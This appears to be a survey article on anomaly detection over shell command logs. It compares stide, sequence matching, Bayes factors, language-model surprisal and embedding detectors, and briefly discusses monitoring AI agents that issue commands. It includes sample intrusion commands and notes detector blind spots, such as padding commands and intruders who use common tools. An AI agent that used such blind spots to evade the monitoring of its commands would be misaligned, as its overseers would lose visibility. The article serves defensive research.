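# Anomaly detection in shell command sequences: are the outliers attacks or new administrative work?

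## Commands, profiles and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection in shell command sequences is a computer security technique. A program learns from past activity which commands a person or machine normally runs, scores new activity against that history, and raises an alarm when the activity looks improbable. Researchers have worked on it since the 1980s, mostly hoping to catch intruders whose methods nobody has catalogued yet.

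An *outlier*, or anomaly, is a command, sequence or session that a model of past activity scores as improbable or far from the rest, regardless of intent. Some outliers are attacks, and others are *novel administration*, which is legitimate system work absent from the recorded past activity, such as moving a database to a new server for the first time, using a new tool or making an emergency repair. The practical value of anomaly detection depends on the proportion of attacks to novel administration among the outliers.

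### What the logs keep

A shell is a program that reads lines of text and runs them. The first word of a line names a command and the rest are its arguments. *Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001) gives the Unix example `chmod +777 myfile`. `chmod` changes permissions, and the two arguments let every user read, write and execute `myfile`. If a log keeps only `chmod`, an analyst cannot tell a routine fix from a change that opens a password file to everybody.

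A program started by a shell command cannot read a disk or open a network connection by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. One command can make a great many system calls. *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) lists a data set of 2,698 traces of `lpr`, a program that sends files to a printer, and these total 2.9 million lines, or about 1,080 per trace. Tan and Maxion put the number of distinct kernel calls at only about 243 in one common audit format, whereas anyone can add a new command to a machine by writing a program and naming it.

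The log an anomaly detector reads strongly affects what it can find. The sparsest log is Unix process accounting (`acct`), which records the command name, user, terminal, times and memory used. Schonlau and colleagues used only the command name and user, and did not collect arguments because of privacy concerns. Their log also contained commands that nobody had typed, because running a script (a file of commands) logs every command in it.

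A shell history is more detailed because it can hold the full command line. In *An Application of Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection*, Lane and Brodley (1997) used the histories of four graduate students at Purdue University. They kept command names and switches (options such as the `-l` in `ls -l`) but replaced file names with the number of files, because they reasoned that behaviour mattered more than content. They also marked the start and end of each session, which runs from the start of a shell to its exit, and preserved the order of commands only within a session. Someone who works in two windows at once therefore produces two separate sequences.

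Even a full history records only what the user asked for. Sundaram notes in *An Introduction to Intrusion Detection* that users can define their own abbreviations for commands, which defeats a monitor that reads raw keystrokes, and that keystrokes don't show what a program does once it is running. If an attacker has replaced `ls` with a doctored copy, the history and the accounting log both contain an ordinary `ls`. Only a kernel trace, which lists system calls in order, might look different.

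### Known attacks and departures from a profile

Reading such logs for signs of attack is a form of host-based intrusion detection, which Vigna and Kruegel (2005) define as the analysis of audit data from the operating system or applications to identify malicious activity. The "host" is the individual computer, not the network traffic between computers.

There are two broad ways to detect attacks in a log. Misuse detection, also called signature detection or pattern recognition, searches the log for matches to a list of known attacks. It was the dominant method in practice when *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) appeared, largely because commercial products had concentrated on it. According to the survey, it raises relatively few false alarms but misses many attacks. The list needs constant updating because it has no entries for attacks that nobody has described.

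Anomaly detection builds a *profile*, a model of normal activity for a user, a program, a machine or a whole population, and treats a large enough departure from it as suspect, so it needs no such list. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, says this approach could catch new attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate privilege that are hard to write down as rules. Axelsson also notes that an attacker may gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Researchers were already proposing in 1988 to run the two methods side by side.

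Whether a command counts as an anomaly depends on whose profile it is compared with, because a command that one person runs every day can be new to the profile of everyone else on the system. In Schonlau and colleagues' data on 50 users, almost half of the distinct commands were each used by only one person.

The reasoning behind anomaly detection goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning started from the premise that "exploitation of a system's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use" of that system, and inferred that abnormal patterns of usage could reveal security violations. Gates and Taylor (2006) quote this premise in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* in order to dispute it.

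Even if attacks look abnormal, it does not follow that abnormal activity is probably an attack, which is what anyone who acts on an alarm assumes. Gates and Taylor list the two claims as separate assumptions. Denning left open in the 1987 paper whether anyone could tell anomalies caused by intrusions from those caused by other factors, and so seems to have been aware of the distinction.

### Three kinds of anomaly

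"Abnormal" needs a definition that a program can apply. The most useful one for sequences comes from a 2000 paper by Roy Maxion and Kymie Tan. It uses the *n-gram*, a run of n consecutive items such as commands, system calls or tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). Gates and Taylor summarise the three kinds of anomaly as follows; the shell examples are illustrations.

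- A *foreign symbol* is an item that the profile does not contain at all. An account whose history consists of `cd`, `ls`, `vi` and `make` one day runs `tcpdump`, which captures network traffic.
- A *foreign n-gram* is a sequence that the profile does not contain. In the purest case every item in it is familiar and only the order is new. An account has often run `tar` (pack files into an archive), `scp` (copy to another machine) and `rm` (delete), but never `tar`, `scp`, `rm` in a row.
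- A *rare n-gram* is a sequence that the profile does contain, but seldom. The pair `su`, `shutdown` (become the superuser, switch the machine off) makes up 3 of the 1,000 pairs in an administrator's history.

The threshold for "seldom" is a matter of choice. Gates and Taylor mention 5% as a possible threshold, while Tan and Maxion use 0.5% and say that the figure is arbitrary. The `shutdown` pair is rare by either standard, but a pair with a frequency of 2% would be rare only under the 5% threshold.

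The length of the n-gram also affects what counts as an anomaly. Suppose the history contains `tar`, `scp` on some days and `scp`, `rm` on others. A detector that checks pairs passes `tar`, `scp`, `rm` because both pairs are in the history, while a detector that checks triples flags it. Tan and Maxion call such a sequence a *minimal foreign sequence*, meaning that it is new as a whole although every shorter piece of it is already in the profile. They also stress that an anomaly for one detector need not be an anomaly for another. For instance, a detector that only checks whether a sequence is in a list ignores how often it occurred, so it passes every rare n-gram in the list as normal.

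Gates and Taylor add a change in rate as another kind of anomaly in network monitoring, and the idea carries over easily to shells. Four hundred uses of `scp` in an hour would be odd on an account that averages ten, even if no command or pair of commands were new.

None of these definitions mentions attackers. Maxion and Tan measured how well detectors found anomalies and deliberately did not consider what the anomalies might represent.

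### Unusual is one question, malicious another

Sundaram describes intrusive activity and anomalous activity as two sets that overlap but are not identical. This gives four combinations, and the table includes an invented session for each.

| | Benign | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A developer's ordinary morning: `git pull`, `make test`, `git commit` | A payroll clerk copies the salary file to a memory stick, as every month, but this time for a buyer: `cd payroll`, `cp salaries.csv /media/usb` |
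| **Unusual** | An administrator's first database migration: `pg_dump -Fc shop > shop.dump`, `scp shop.dump db2:`, `ssh db2 pg_restore -C -d postgres shop.dump` | An intruder on an accountant's login: `nc -l 4444 > k`, `chmod +x k`, `./k`, `cat /etc/shadow` |

Denning's premise describes the intruder at the bottom right. The session fetches a program over the network, makes it executable, runs it and prints the file of scrambled passwords, on an account that normally does nothing like this. Anomaly detection can't catch the payroll clerk because, as Lane and Brodley state, it omits violations that stay within the bounds of normal behaviour. Sundaram considers missing such violations far more serious than raising false alarms.

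The migration is the hard case. The administrator writes the whole contents of a database to a file, copies the file to another machine and loads it there. If this account has never run `pg_dump`, the session contains a foreign symbol and therefore several foreign n-grams. It also closely resembles theft, since someone stealing the shop's customer records could type the same first two lines. An approved change request, or a conversation with a manager the week before, distinguishes the administrator from the thief, but neither is in the shell history.

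A session of the same kind can also move between rows while the intent stays the same. Once the administrator has migrated a few databases and someone has updated the profile, migration becomes usual. This change in normal activity over time is called *drift*, and it makes an old profile wrong even if there is no attacker.

The line between malicious and benign activity also depends on each site's policy, so Gates and Taylor decline to define "malicious." Their example is peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military network may forbid and a university may regard as normal. A detector that does well at one site can therefore raise many false alarms at another, even when the activity is the same.

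A *masquerader* is someone who uses another person's account. Real examples are hard to obtain, partly because, as Schonlau and colleagues remark, operators are reluctant to release data that would amount to admitting a break-in. In most experiments on command histories, researchers therefore simulate a masquerader by inserting an ordinary user's routine commands into someone else's record. Detecting those commands shows that a detector can tell two people apart, but not that it can recognise harm.

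### Four rates

Four quantities describe how well a detector does, and people confuse them constantly. The first three below follow Axelsson's definitions.

The *detection rate* is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign events that do. Researchers can estimate both by running the detector on events they already know to be attacks or benign. *Precision*, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate, is the share of alarms that are attacks. It matters most to the person who has to answer the alarms. Precision depends on the first two rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all scored events that are attacks. When attacks are very rare, even a detector with a very low false-alarm rate can have low precision.

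All four need a unit of analysis, such as a single command or a block of commands. Schonlau and colleagues scored blocks of 100 commands. A false-alarm rate of 1% on such blocks means one false alarm in 10,000 benign commands, whereas a 1% rate on single commands means 100 false alarms in the same 10,000. Gates and Taylor criticize a network study for reporting false-alarm rates of 4% and 14% without making clear whether the rates were per packet, per session or per something else.

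Older terminology can also mislead. Lane and Brodley use "false negative" for a harmless action that the system flags as anomalous, because they treat the account's rightful owner as the positive case. Most later researchers would call the same event a false positive, so "false alarm" is a clearer term.

### When the user is an AI agent

Until recently, the commands in these logs came from people or from scripts that people had written. Many now come from *AI agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading their output. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can write shell commands as well as prose. For example, someone might instruct an agent to find out why a website is slow. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next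 command based on that result. This repeats until the model ends the task.

In 1997, Lane and Brodley described human work at a shell in much the same way, as a person with a goal issuing commands and the computer's responses prompting the next ones. An agent's commands can look identical to an administrator's in an accounting log, since `pg_dump` leaves the same entry whichever of them runs it. However, the software around an agent can also store the instruction it received and the text the model wrote between commands, which no shell history of the 1990s contained.

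The evidence on how often outliers are attacks comes from four sources. Theory shows how precision depends on the base rate of attacks and the detector's error rates. Controlled experiments have reliable labels because the researchers inserted the foreign commands themselves, but the "attacks" are often other people's everyday work. Production logs contain real, varied administrative work, but someone has to investigate each alarm to learn what it was. The newest source is reports from organisations that monitor AI agents, a kind of user for which nobody yet has decades of ordinary history to compare against.

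## How n-gram, Markov and language models score commands

Methods for scoring commands differ in what they store in the profile and in what raises the score. Fournier, Aloise and Costa (2023) argue in *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* that most published anomaly detectors would be better described as novelty detectors, because a further mechanism is needed to decide whether new behaviour is normal or abnormal.

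### Windows missing from a list

The simplest profile is a list of every short run of system calls that appears in recordings of a program's normal operation. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, give a small example. A program makes seven calls: `open`, `read`, `mmap`, `mmap`, `open`, `read`, `mmap` (`mmap` maps a file into memory). A window of length k = 3 slides along the trace one call at a time and yields five runs. The last repeats the first, so the list has four entries:

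- `open, read, mmap`
- `read, mmap, mmap`
- `mmap, mmap, open`
- `mmap, open, read`

If the sixth call in a later run is `mmap` instead of `read`, two of the five windows, `mmap, open, mmap` and `open, mmap, mmap`, are missing from the list, so the mismatch rate is 40%. Hofmeyr and colleagues also count the positions in which each mismatch differs from the closest entry (the minimal Hamming distance). Here both distances are 1.

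A plain count of mismatches grows with the length of the trace, which is awkward for programs that never stop. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, therefore count only the recent ones. Their method, *stide* (sequence time-delay embedding), computes a "locality frame count" after each call:

$$\mathrm{LFC}_t = \sum_{i=t-19}^{t} m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the window ending at call $i$ is missing from the list and 0 otherwise. The detector raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold between 1 and 20. Warrender and colleagues chose a local count because all the real intrusions they had studied produced mismatches in clusters. A local count can also keep isolated changes from raising an alarm. With windows of length six, one changed call can cause at most six mismatches, so reaching a threshold of seven takes at least two changes close together.

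Like any detector that only checks a list, stide accepts every n-gram that appeared in training, however rare. To test whether rare sequences are suspicious too, the variant *t-stide* also counts as a mismatch any window that makes up less than 0.001% of the training data. The cutoff in occurrences therefore depends on the amount of training data. In one set of `lpr` traces with 568,733 calls, a window is rare if it occurred five times or fewer. For the `login` program, with only 8,894 calls, a window that occurred once makes up about 0.011%, so no window on the list can count as rare and t-stide is identical to stide.

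Warrender and colleagues also tried a hidden Markov model, which represents a program as moving between unobserved states. Each state has its own probabilities for the next system call and the next state, and the method flags a call that only improbable moves or outputs could have produced. Training the model on their largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for the other methods.

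### Partial matches with a user's history

Exact matching suits programs, which repeat themselves. Lane and Brodley rejected it for people, because a long sequence is very unlikely to appear exactly in someone's history. Their measure counts partial matches and scores them higher when the matching items are adjacent, since adjacent matches are less likely to be a coincidence.

The score for two sequences of length $n$ starts at 0, and a counter $c$ starts at 1. At each position in order, a match adds $c$ to the score and then increases $c$ by 1, while a mismatch resets $c$ to 1. The score lies between 0 and $n(n+1)/2$.

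The sequences `ls <1> ; vi` and `ls <1> cat <3>`, where `<1>` stands for one file name and `<3>` for three, match in the first two positions and score 1 + 2 = 3. The sequences `ls -l <1> ;` and `ls -a <1> cat` also match in two positions, but with a gap between them, so they score 1 + 1 = 2. Two identical sequences of 12 items score 78. If only the last item differs, the score is 66. If only the seventh differs, it is 21 + 15 = 36, so one changed item in the middle of a long sequence can lower the score by more than half.

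The similarity of a new sequence to a user's history is its score against the best match in that history:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s, L) = \max_{s' \in L} \mathrm{Sim}(s, s')$$

These scores vary widely from one command to the next, partly because people interrupt their work for things like urgent email. Lane and Brodley therefore averaged the scores over a window of 80 sequences and called the window abnormal if the mean was 15 or less, 15 being the score for five adjacent matches.

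Training only on the owner's commands requires an assumption about how other users behave. The closed-world assumption is that anything absent from the owner's history came from a different user. This is false by definition for novel administration, which is the owner's own work but doesn't appear in the history.

### New commands that few people use

Schonlau and Theus devised a score that ignores order completely and looks for commands that are new to the user and unpopular with everybody else. Schonlau and colleagues give it as

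$$x_u = \frac{1}{n_u} \sum_k W_{uk}\left(1 - \frac{U_k}{U}\right) n_{uk}$$

where $n_{uk}$ is the number of times user $u$ ran command $k$ in the block, $n_u$ is the length of the block, and $U_k$ out of $U$ users have ever run $k$. The bracket is 0 for a command that everyone has used and 1 for one that nobody has. The weight $W_{uk}$ is +1 if the command is new to this user. If it is not new, the weight is $-v_{uk}/v_k$, where $v_{uk}$ is the command's share of the user's history and $v_k$ is the sum of those shares over all users. New commands therefore push the score up, and commands that are characteristic of this user pull it down.

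A command that is new to the user but that 40 of the 50 users have run adds only 0.2 to the sum, while a command new to everyone adds 1. The alarm threshold was 0.2319, so if the rest of a 100-command block contributes nothing, it takes 24 entirely new commands to raise an alarm. Blocks that score below −0.05 go into the profile. Schonlau and colleagues made this second threshold stricter because an intruder who mostly uses common commands can score just below zero while adding a few private commands to the profile.

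### Transitions and the Bayes factor

A one-step Markov model, or bigram model, stores the probability of each command given the previous one, $p_{jk} = P(\text{next} = k \mid \text{previous} = j)$. The obvious estimate is $N_{jk}/N_j$, the fraction of past occurrences of $j$ that were followed by $k$. This gives any pair not in the history zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal. Several hundred commands form tens of thousands of possible pairs, and most users have never produced most of them.

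DuMouchel (1999), in *Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities*, deals with this by mixing the observed share with the command's overall frequency:

$$p_{jk} = \frac{N_{jk} + \nu_j q_k}{N_j + \nu_j}$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability that this user runs $k$, whatever came before. The constant $\nu_j$ acts like a number of imaginary observations. It comes from the data, and it is larger the less the previous command $j$ helps predict the next one. DuMouchel also smooths $q_k$ towards the frequencies in the whole population, so a command that others use but this user never has still gets a small probability, which shrinks as the user's history grows without it.

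A threshold on surprisal under $p_{jk}$ would already make a detector. DuMouchel instead compares two explanations of a block of $T$ commands. Under $H_0$, the owner produced them according to the profile. Under $H_1$, someone drew them independently from an unknown set of command frequencies, which DuMouchel models with a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over sets of frequencies) fitted to all users. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two probabilities:

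$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{P(C_1,\dots,C_T \mid H_1)}{P(C_1,\dots,C_T \mid H_0)}$$

Its logarithm is a sum with one term per command:

$$\log \frac{\alpha_k + i}{(\alpha + t)\, p_{jk}}$$

In this term, $t$ is the number of commands so far in the block, $i$ is how many of them were $k$, $\alpha_k$ reflects how common $k$ is in the population, and $\alpha$ is the sum of the $\alpha_k$. Each term is the surprisal under the owner's profile minus the surprisal under the alternative, which cancels whatever makes a command hard to predict for anybody. DuMouchel also caps each term at ±10 so that no single command can determine the result.

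DuMouchel notes that one could fit $H_1$ to a database of intrusion records if one existed. None did, so the alternative to the account's owner is in effect another user at the same site. An administrator who takes over a colleague's job for a week would fit $H_1$ rather well.

The alarm threshold differs between users because some people are less predictable than others, even without an intruder. To keep up with changes in a user's behaviour, the method adds new blocks to the profile only if they and their neighbouring blocks raised no alarm, and it gradually gives old counts less weight.

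Schonlau and colleagues tested two further scores that fill in the picture. The hybrid multistep Markov model looks back ten commands instead of one. A full ten-step table would be impossibly large, so the model uses a single transition table and a weight for each of the ten lags:

$$P(c_0 \mid c_1,\dots,c_{10}) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \lambda_i\, r(c_0 \mid c_i)$$

The method groups each user's rare and unseen commands as "other". If these make up more than 20% of a block, which happened 8% of the time, it ignores command order and compares only command frequencies. In both cases, the score is a likelihood ratio between the account's owner and the best-fitting other user.

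The compression score is the number of extra bytes that the Unix `compress` program needs when the new block $c$ follows the training data $C$:

$$x = \mathrm{compress}(\{C, c\}) - \mathrm{compress}(C)$$

Commands that resemble the history compress well, and so do commands that merely repeat themselves.

### Sed, ln, sh

In the experiment by Schonlau and colleagues, a masquerader on the account of "user 9" mostly repeated `sed`, `ln`, `sh` (edit text, make a link to a file, start a shell) for about 700 commands. The account's owner had used all three commands, but never `ln` straight after `sed` or `sh` straight after `ln`. The transition-based scores rose sharply, while the uniqueness and compression scores fell.

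The following invented numbers show why. A user's history has 1,000 commands, including 60 `sed`, 40 `ln` and 100 `sh`. Of the 50 users on the system, 30 have run `sed`, 20 have run `ln` and 40 have run `sh`. This user accounts for a tenth of the summed shares $v_k$ for `sed`, a fifth for `ln` and a tenth for `sh`. The uniqueness contributions are then:

- `sed`: −0.1 × (1 − 30/50) = −0.04
- `ln`: −0.2 × (1 − 20/50) = −0.12
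- `sh`: −0.1 × (1 − 40/50) = −0.02

A block that repeats the three commands scores their average, −0.06, which is far below the alarm threshold of 0.2319. Because the score is also below −0.05, the detector would add the masquerader's commands to the owner's profile.

For the bigram model, we set $\nu_j = 10$ throughout and let $q_k$ be the plain frequencies 0.06, 0.04 and 0.10. We assume the user habitually runs `sed`, `sh`, `ln`, with the pair counts in the table.

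| Transition | Times in history | Smoothed probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sed` → `ln` | 0 of 60 | 0.4/70 = 0.0057 | 7.5 bits |
| `ln` → `sh` | 0 of 40 | 1/50 = 0.020 | 5.6 bits |
| `sh` → `sed` | 10 of 100 | 10.6/110 = 0.096 | 3.4 bits |
| `sed` → `sh` | 30 of 60 | 31/70 = 0.44 | 1.2 bits |
| `sh` → `ln` | 20 of 100 | 20.4/110 = 0.19 | 2.4 bits |
| `ln` → `sed` | 24 of 40 | 24.6/50 = 0.49 | 1.0 bits |

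Repeating `sed`, `ln`, `sh` averages 5.5 bits per command, while the habitual `sed`, `sh`, `ln` averages 1.5. Both have a uniqueness score of −0.06 because they contain the same commands the same number of times.

The Bayes factor separates the new order from the familiar one more clearly. As the block goes on, $H_1$ adjusts to three commands each appearing a third of the time, and its surprisal falls towards $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. Each command in the new order then adds as much as 3.9 bits of evidence against the owner, while each command in the familiar order adds roughly none.

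The commands would get the same score if the owner had written a new installation script that afternoon. A script that edits a configuration file, links it into place and starts a shell would leave exactly these commands in the log.

### Surprisal and the length of the line

A language model extends the bigram in two ways. It conditions on everything earlier in the line, or in the session, instead of one command. It also works on tokens, so it scores arguments, paths and punctuation as well as command names. Its raw output is a probability for each token given the tokens before it. For a line $x$ of $T$ tokens, the summed and averaged surprisal are

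$$S(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad H(x) = \frac{S(x)}{T}$$

Many papers report perplexity, $2^{H}$, which ranks lines in the same order as the average.

Choosing to sum or average the bits per token can reverse the ranking of commands. A routine 40-token line at 2 bits per token, such as a backup command with many options, scores higher than an 8-token line at 5 bits per token when the bits are summed, but lower when they are averaged. The third line in the table has 39 very predictable tokens at 1 bit each and a single improbable one at 20 bits.

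| Line | Sum | Average | Perplexity | Highest single token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens at 2 bits | 80 bits | 2.0 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| 8 tokens at 5 bits | 40 bits | 5.0 bits | 32 | 5 bits |
| 39 tokens at 1 bit, one at 20 | 59 bits | 1.5 bits | 2.8 | 20 bits |

Summing the token scores ranks the long, routine line first and the short, odd line last. Averaging them ranks the short, odd line first and the line with the surprising token last. Only taking the maximum ranks the line with the surprising token first. A detector that sums will tend to send analysts long, harmless lines, while one that averages gives attackers a reason to pad commands with ordinary arguments.

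Methods differ in how they combine the probabilities of individual calls into a score for the whole sequence. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (2016) sets a threshold on the average score per call. Fournier and colleagues argue for perplexity because joint probability falls as a request gets longer. If every call has a probability of 95%, a request of 16 calls has a joint probability of 44% and one of 24 calls has 29%, even though the calls in the longer request are no more unusual. Both requests have a perplexity of 1.05.

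By contrast, *BEAR* (2024), which uses language models to rank statements of fact, recommends summing token scores instead of averaging them. Its example is the word "souvenir", which one tokenizer splits into three pieces. The last piece is almost certain given the first two, so averaging makes the whole word look more probable than it should.

These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The statements in BEAR differ mainly in the answer, whereas the requests in Fournier and colleagues' training data range from 238 to 4,645 system calls, so a sum would mostly measure length. Shell lines also vary greatly in length, so the average seems the better default, ideally reported with the highest single-token score.

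Another weakness of next-token scoring is that one odd token can distort the scores of the tokens after it. Li, Keutchayan and colleagues show this in *GPT-based Self-supervised Anomaly Detection in Command Lines* with `rlogin vaxc -8`, which logs in to a machine named `vaxc`. When they misspelled `rlogin` as `rlogon`, the probability of the correct token `vaxc` fell to 0.96%, which adds 6.7 bits to the line's surprisal. The probability rose to 99.52% when they replaced the misspelling in the context.

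Li and colleagues train a model to repair corrupted command lines. The model reads the whole line and writes out the closest legitimate version. If the output matches the input, the line passes. Otherwise, the score depends on how improbable the typed token was compared with the token the model rated most probable at that position. This method uses context from both sides of a token and can handle missing or extra tokens. Li and colleagues mostly tested it on lines they had damaged at random, so their results mainly measure how well it detects that damage. They acknowledge that its performance on real attacks is not fully known.

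Context can also come from earlier log entries. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, compress recent entries into a few artificial tokens and insert these before the entry to be scored. They then smooth the perplexities over time with a filter similar to a moving average. They do this because attacks come in bursts, which is also the reason for stide's locality frame and Lane and Brodley's 80-sequence window. Smoothing raised their average AUC (the probability that a random attack entry outscores a random benign one) from 0.889 to 0.929. However, the filter also averages over later entries, so a live detector would have to wait for those before it could finish the score.

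The average AUC of 0.929 includes an adjusted result from one of the ten data sets. Benign entries in that set typically outscored attacks, and Otsu and colleagues counted its AUC as 0.746 instead of 0.254. Using 0.254, the average is about 0.88. They attribute the failure to a large volume of benign entries specific to that data set, meaning that legitimate activity new to the model scored as more anomalous than the attack.

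### Masked tokens

Models such as BERT train on a different task. The training program hides some of the tokens in a text and the model fills them in from the words on both sides. To score a line with such a model, one masks each token in turn, takes the log probability of the hidden token, and sums. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) calls the result the pseudo-log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

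where $W_{\setminus t}$ is the line without token $t$. It is "pseudo" because these conditional probabilities do not multiply to the probability of the line. It is also slower, since a 40-token line needs 40 passes through the model.

A masked language model predicts each hidden token from the tokens on both sides of it. Given `[MASK] http://*/*.sh bash`, an example from *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* (Lin, Guo and Chen, 2024), it can infer that the hidden token is probably `curl` or `wget`. A left-to-right model would have to guess this first token without any context. The example also shows that a model can assign high probability to a line that resembles an attack, because downloading a script and running it is a familiar pattern.

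Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that plain masked scoring makes words outside the vocabulary look more predictable than they are. The tokenizer splits such a word into pieces, and when the program masks one piece, the model can guess it from the others. Their correction also masks the remaining pieces of the word to the right. They worked with ordinary sentences, but the same bias should affect the name of a tool that nobody in the company has run before, which an anomaly detector is supposed to notice.

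Some detectors count misses instead of using the size of the surprisal. A token is a miss if it was not among the model's k most likely predictions, and the detector flags a sequence with too many misses as an anomaly. IPAM, one of the older methods that Schonlau and colleagues tested, did this with bigrams and k = 4. Counting misses is robust to a single extreme value, but with k = 4 it treats the fifth most likely command the same as a one-in-a-million command.

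### Distance instead of probability

Other detectors use the model's internal representation of a line instead of its probabilities. This representation, called an *embedding*, is a list of several hundred numbers, and similar lines have embeddings that are close together. An outlier is a line whose embedding is far from the rest or in an unusual direction.

Lin and colleagues train a BERT-sized model on command lines and average its token embeddings to get one vector $f(t)$ for each line $t$. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. Keeping only those directions and rebuilding each vector from them leaves an error:

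$$L_{\mathrm{PCA}}(t) = \lVert W^{\top} W f(t) - f(t) \rVert_2^2$$

where the rows of $W$ are the directions kept. A two-dimensional case makes this concrete. If nearly all points lie along the diagonal, PCA keeps the diagonal. The point (3, 3) comes back unchanged, with an error of 0. The point (3, −1) comes back as (1, 1), with an error of 2² + 2² = 8.

In Lin and colleagues' test data, a `masscan` command that scanned every port of a machine had an error of about 230 and ranked among the top ten of 10 million lines. But harmless `mv` commands with very long lists of file names also scored high.

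An isolation forest picks one of the numbers in the embedding at random, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats until each point is alone. Points in sparse regions need few cuts. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, a random first cut isolates 100 with a probability of 96/99, or 97%. The usual score is $2^{-\bar{h}/c}$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the point over many random trees and $c$ is the average expected for a sample of that size. Scores near 1 indicate outliers. This score can disagree with reconstruction error. In the diagonal example, the point (300, 300) has no reconstruction error, but an isolation forest would isolate it almost immediately.

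Disagreements like this are one reason to combine detectors. CrowdStrike's *BERT Embeddings* compared PCA, isolation forests, autoencoders (neural networks that compress and rebuild the vector, as PCA does, but more flexibly), a method based on the joint distribution of the features, and an ensemble of all four. *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT* (Liu and Buford, 2023) applied the same four methods to whole sessions and averaged their normalised scores. In work presented in 2025, the security company Sophos paired PCA and an isolation forest with a clustering method that measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. *SENTINEL* (2026), a system for Windows command lines, gives the autoencoder a much smaller role, helping to sort alarms, because removing it changed classification results by only 0.4–0.6%.

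Long commands also cause trouble, because averaging many token vectors into one dilutes a short telltale pattern. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) reports that most embedding models failed to group commands with the same reverse-shell pattern (a connection that gives an outsider control of a machine), because longer lines blurred the pattern. Simple models that matched text fragments did as well as the embeddings.

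Otsu and colleagues saw a similar effect in an older detector that compresses each log entry into one vector. When they doubled the maximum input from 32 to 64 tokens, the older detector's average AUC dropped from 0.958 to 0.798, compared with a drop from 0.983 to 0.961 for their own perplexity score. Liu and Buford, however, found that sessions with more tokens generally had higher anomaly scores, since long sessions tend to contain complicated and uncommon work. A long session of legitimate administration is therefore likely to look anomalous, while a short malicious fragment inside it may add little to the score.

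### Whose past counts as normal

The formulas matter less, in some ways, than the choice of data behind them.

| Method | Source of the profile | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stide (Warrender and colleagues) | One program's traces | Clusters of unlisted windows |
| Sequence matching (Lane and Brodley) | One user's history | Little overlap with any past sequence |
| Uniqueness (Schonlau and colleagues) | One user's history, plus each command's popularity among 50 users | New, unpopular commands |
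| Bayes factor (DuMouchel) | One user's transitions, against the population's command frequencies | Commands that fit "someone else" better |
| PCA on embeddings (Lin and colleagues) | 30 million lines from about 100,000 machines | Lines unlike the bulk of all lines |
| Averaged detectors (Liu and Buford) | 1.15 million sessions from over 15,000 users | Sessions unlike the bulk of all sessions |

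Programs are easier to profile than users. Hofmeyr and colleagues monitored privileged programs partly because each performs a limited function that changes little over time, while users do many different things and change their habits. But each program's profile is specific to a software version, a configuration and a local pattern of use, so an ordinary upgrade can make it obsolete.

User profiles and population models make different mistakes. The administrator's first database migration is new to the administrator's own profile, but in a company with 15,000 users someone runs `pg_dump` every day, so a population model will probably pass it. The same model may also pass `nc -l 4444 > k` on the accountant's login, because network engineers use `nc` regularly and the model has no record of what accountants do. A user profile flags both sessions. The Bayes factor does too, because both sessions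 look like another employee's work.

Moving from user profiles to a population model therefore removes many false alarms about common kinds of administration but misses intruders who use common tools. Liu and Buford openly accept this, saying that masquerade detection looks for imitators, while they aim to find suspicious command patterns regardless of who typed them. A profile for each job would at least separate the migration from the intruder in this example, but it would not help detect an administrator who steals the database.

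### What happens to "never seen"

The older methods distinguish only between commands that appear in the history and those that don't. When a command is missing from the history, stide reports a mismatch, uniqueness gives it a weight of +1, and the multistep model assigns it to the category "other". Smoothing makes this distinction slightly less sharp, but programmers still have to handle unseen commands as a separate category.

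Subword tokens can represent any string, including a command that nobody has ever run. Lin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (50,000 tokens for Lin and colleagues, 30,000 for Li and colleagues). A new command is then an unusual sequence of known tokens, so its surprisal is high but finite.

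This makes novelty a matter of degree, which is often sensible. If the logs are full of `pg_dump`, the related `pg_dumpall` should score only a few bits higher, while a randomly named program scores many bits higher. But random strings are also common in harmless work. For example, `kill -9 24792` ends with a process number that the operating system assigned, and no model can predict it. Li and colleagues' model flagged a line of this kind. Liu and Buford avoid the problem by masking numbers before training. An embedding might avoid it too, since `kill` commands with different numbers should land close together.

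Cleaning the data can remove an intruder's commands before any model scores them. To get rid of typing errors such as `dcoker` for `docker`, Lin and colleagues suggest keeping only lines whose command is on a list. One way they propose to make the list is to drop names with extremely low frequency, which would also remove an intruder's program with a unique name.

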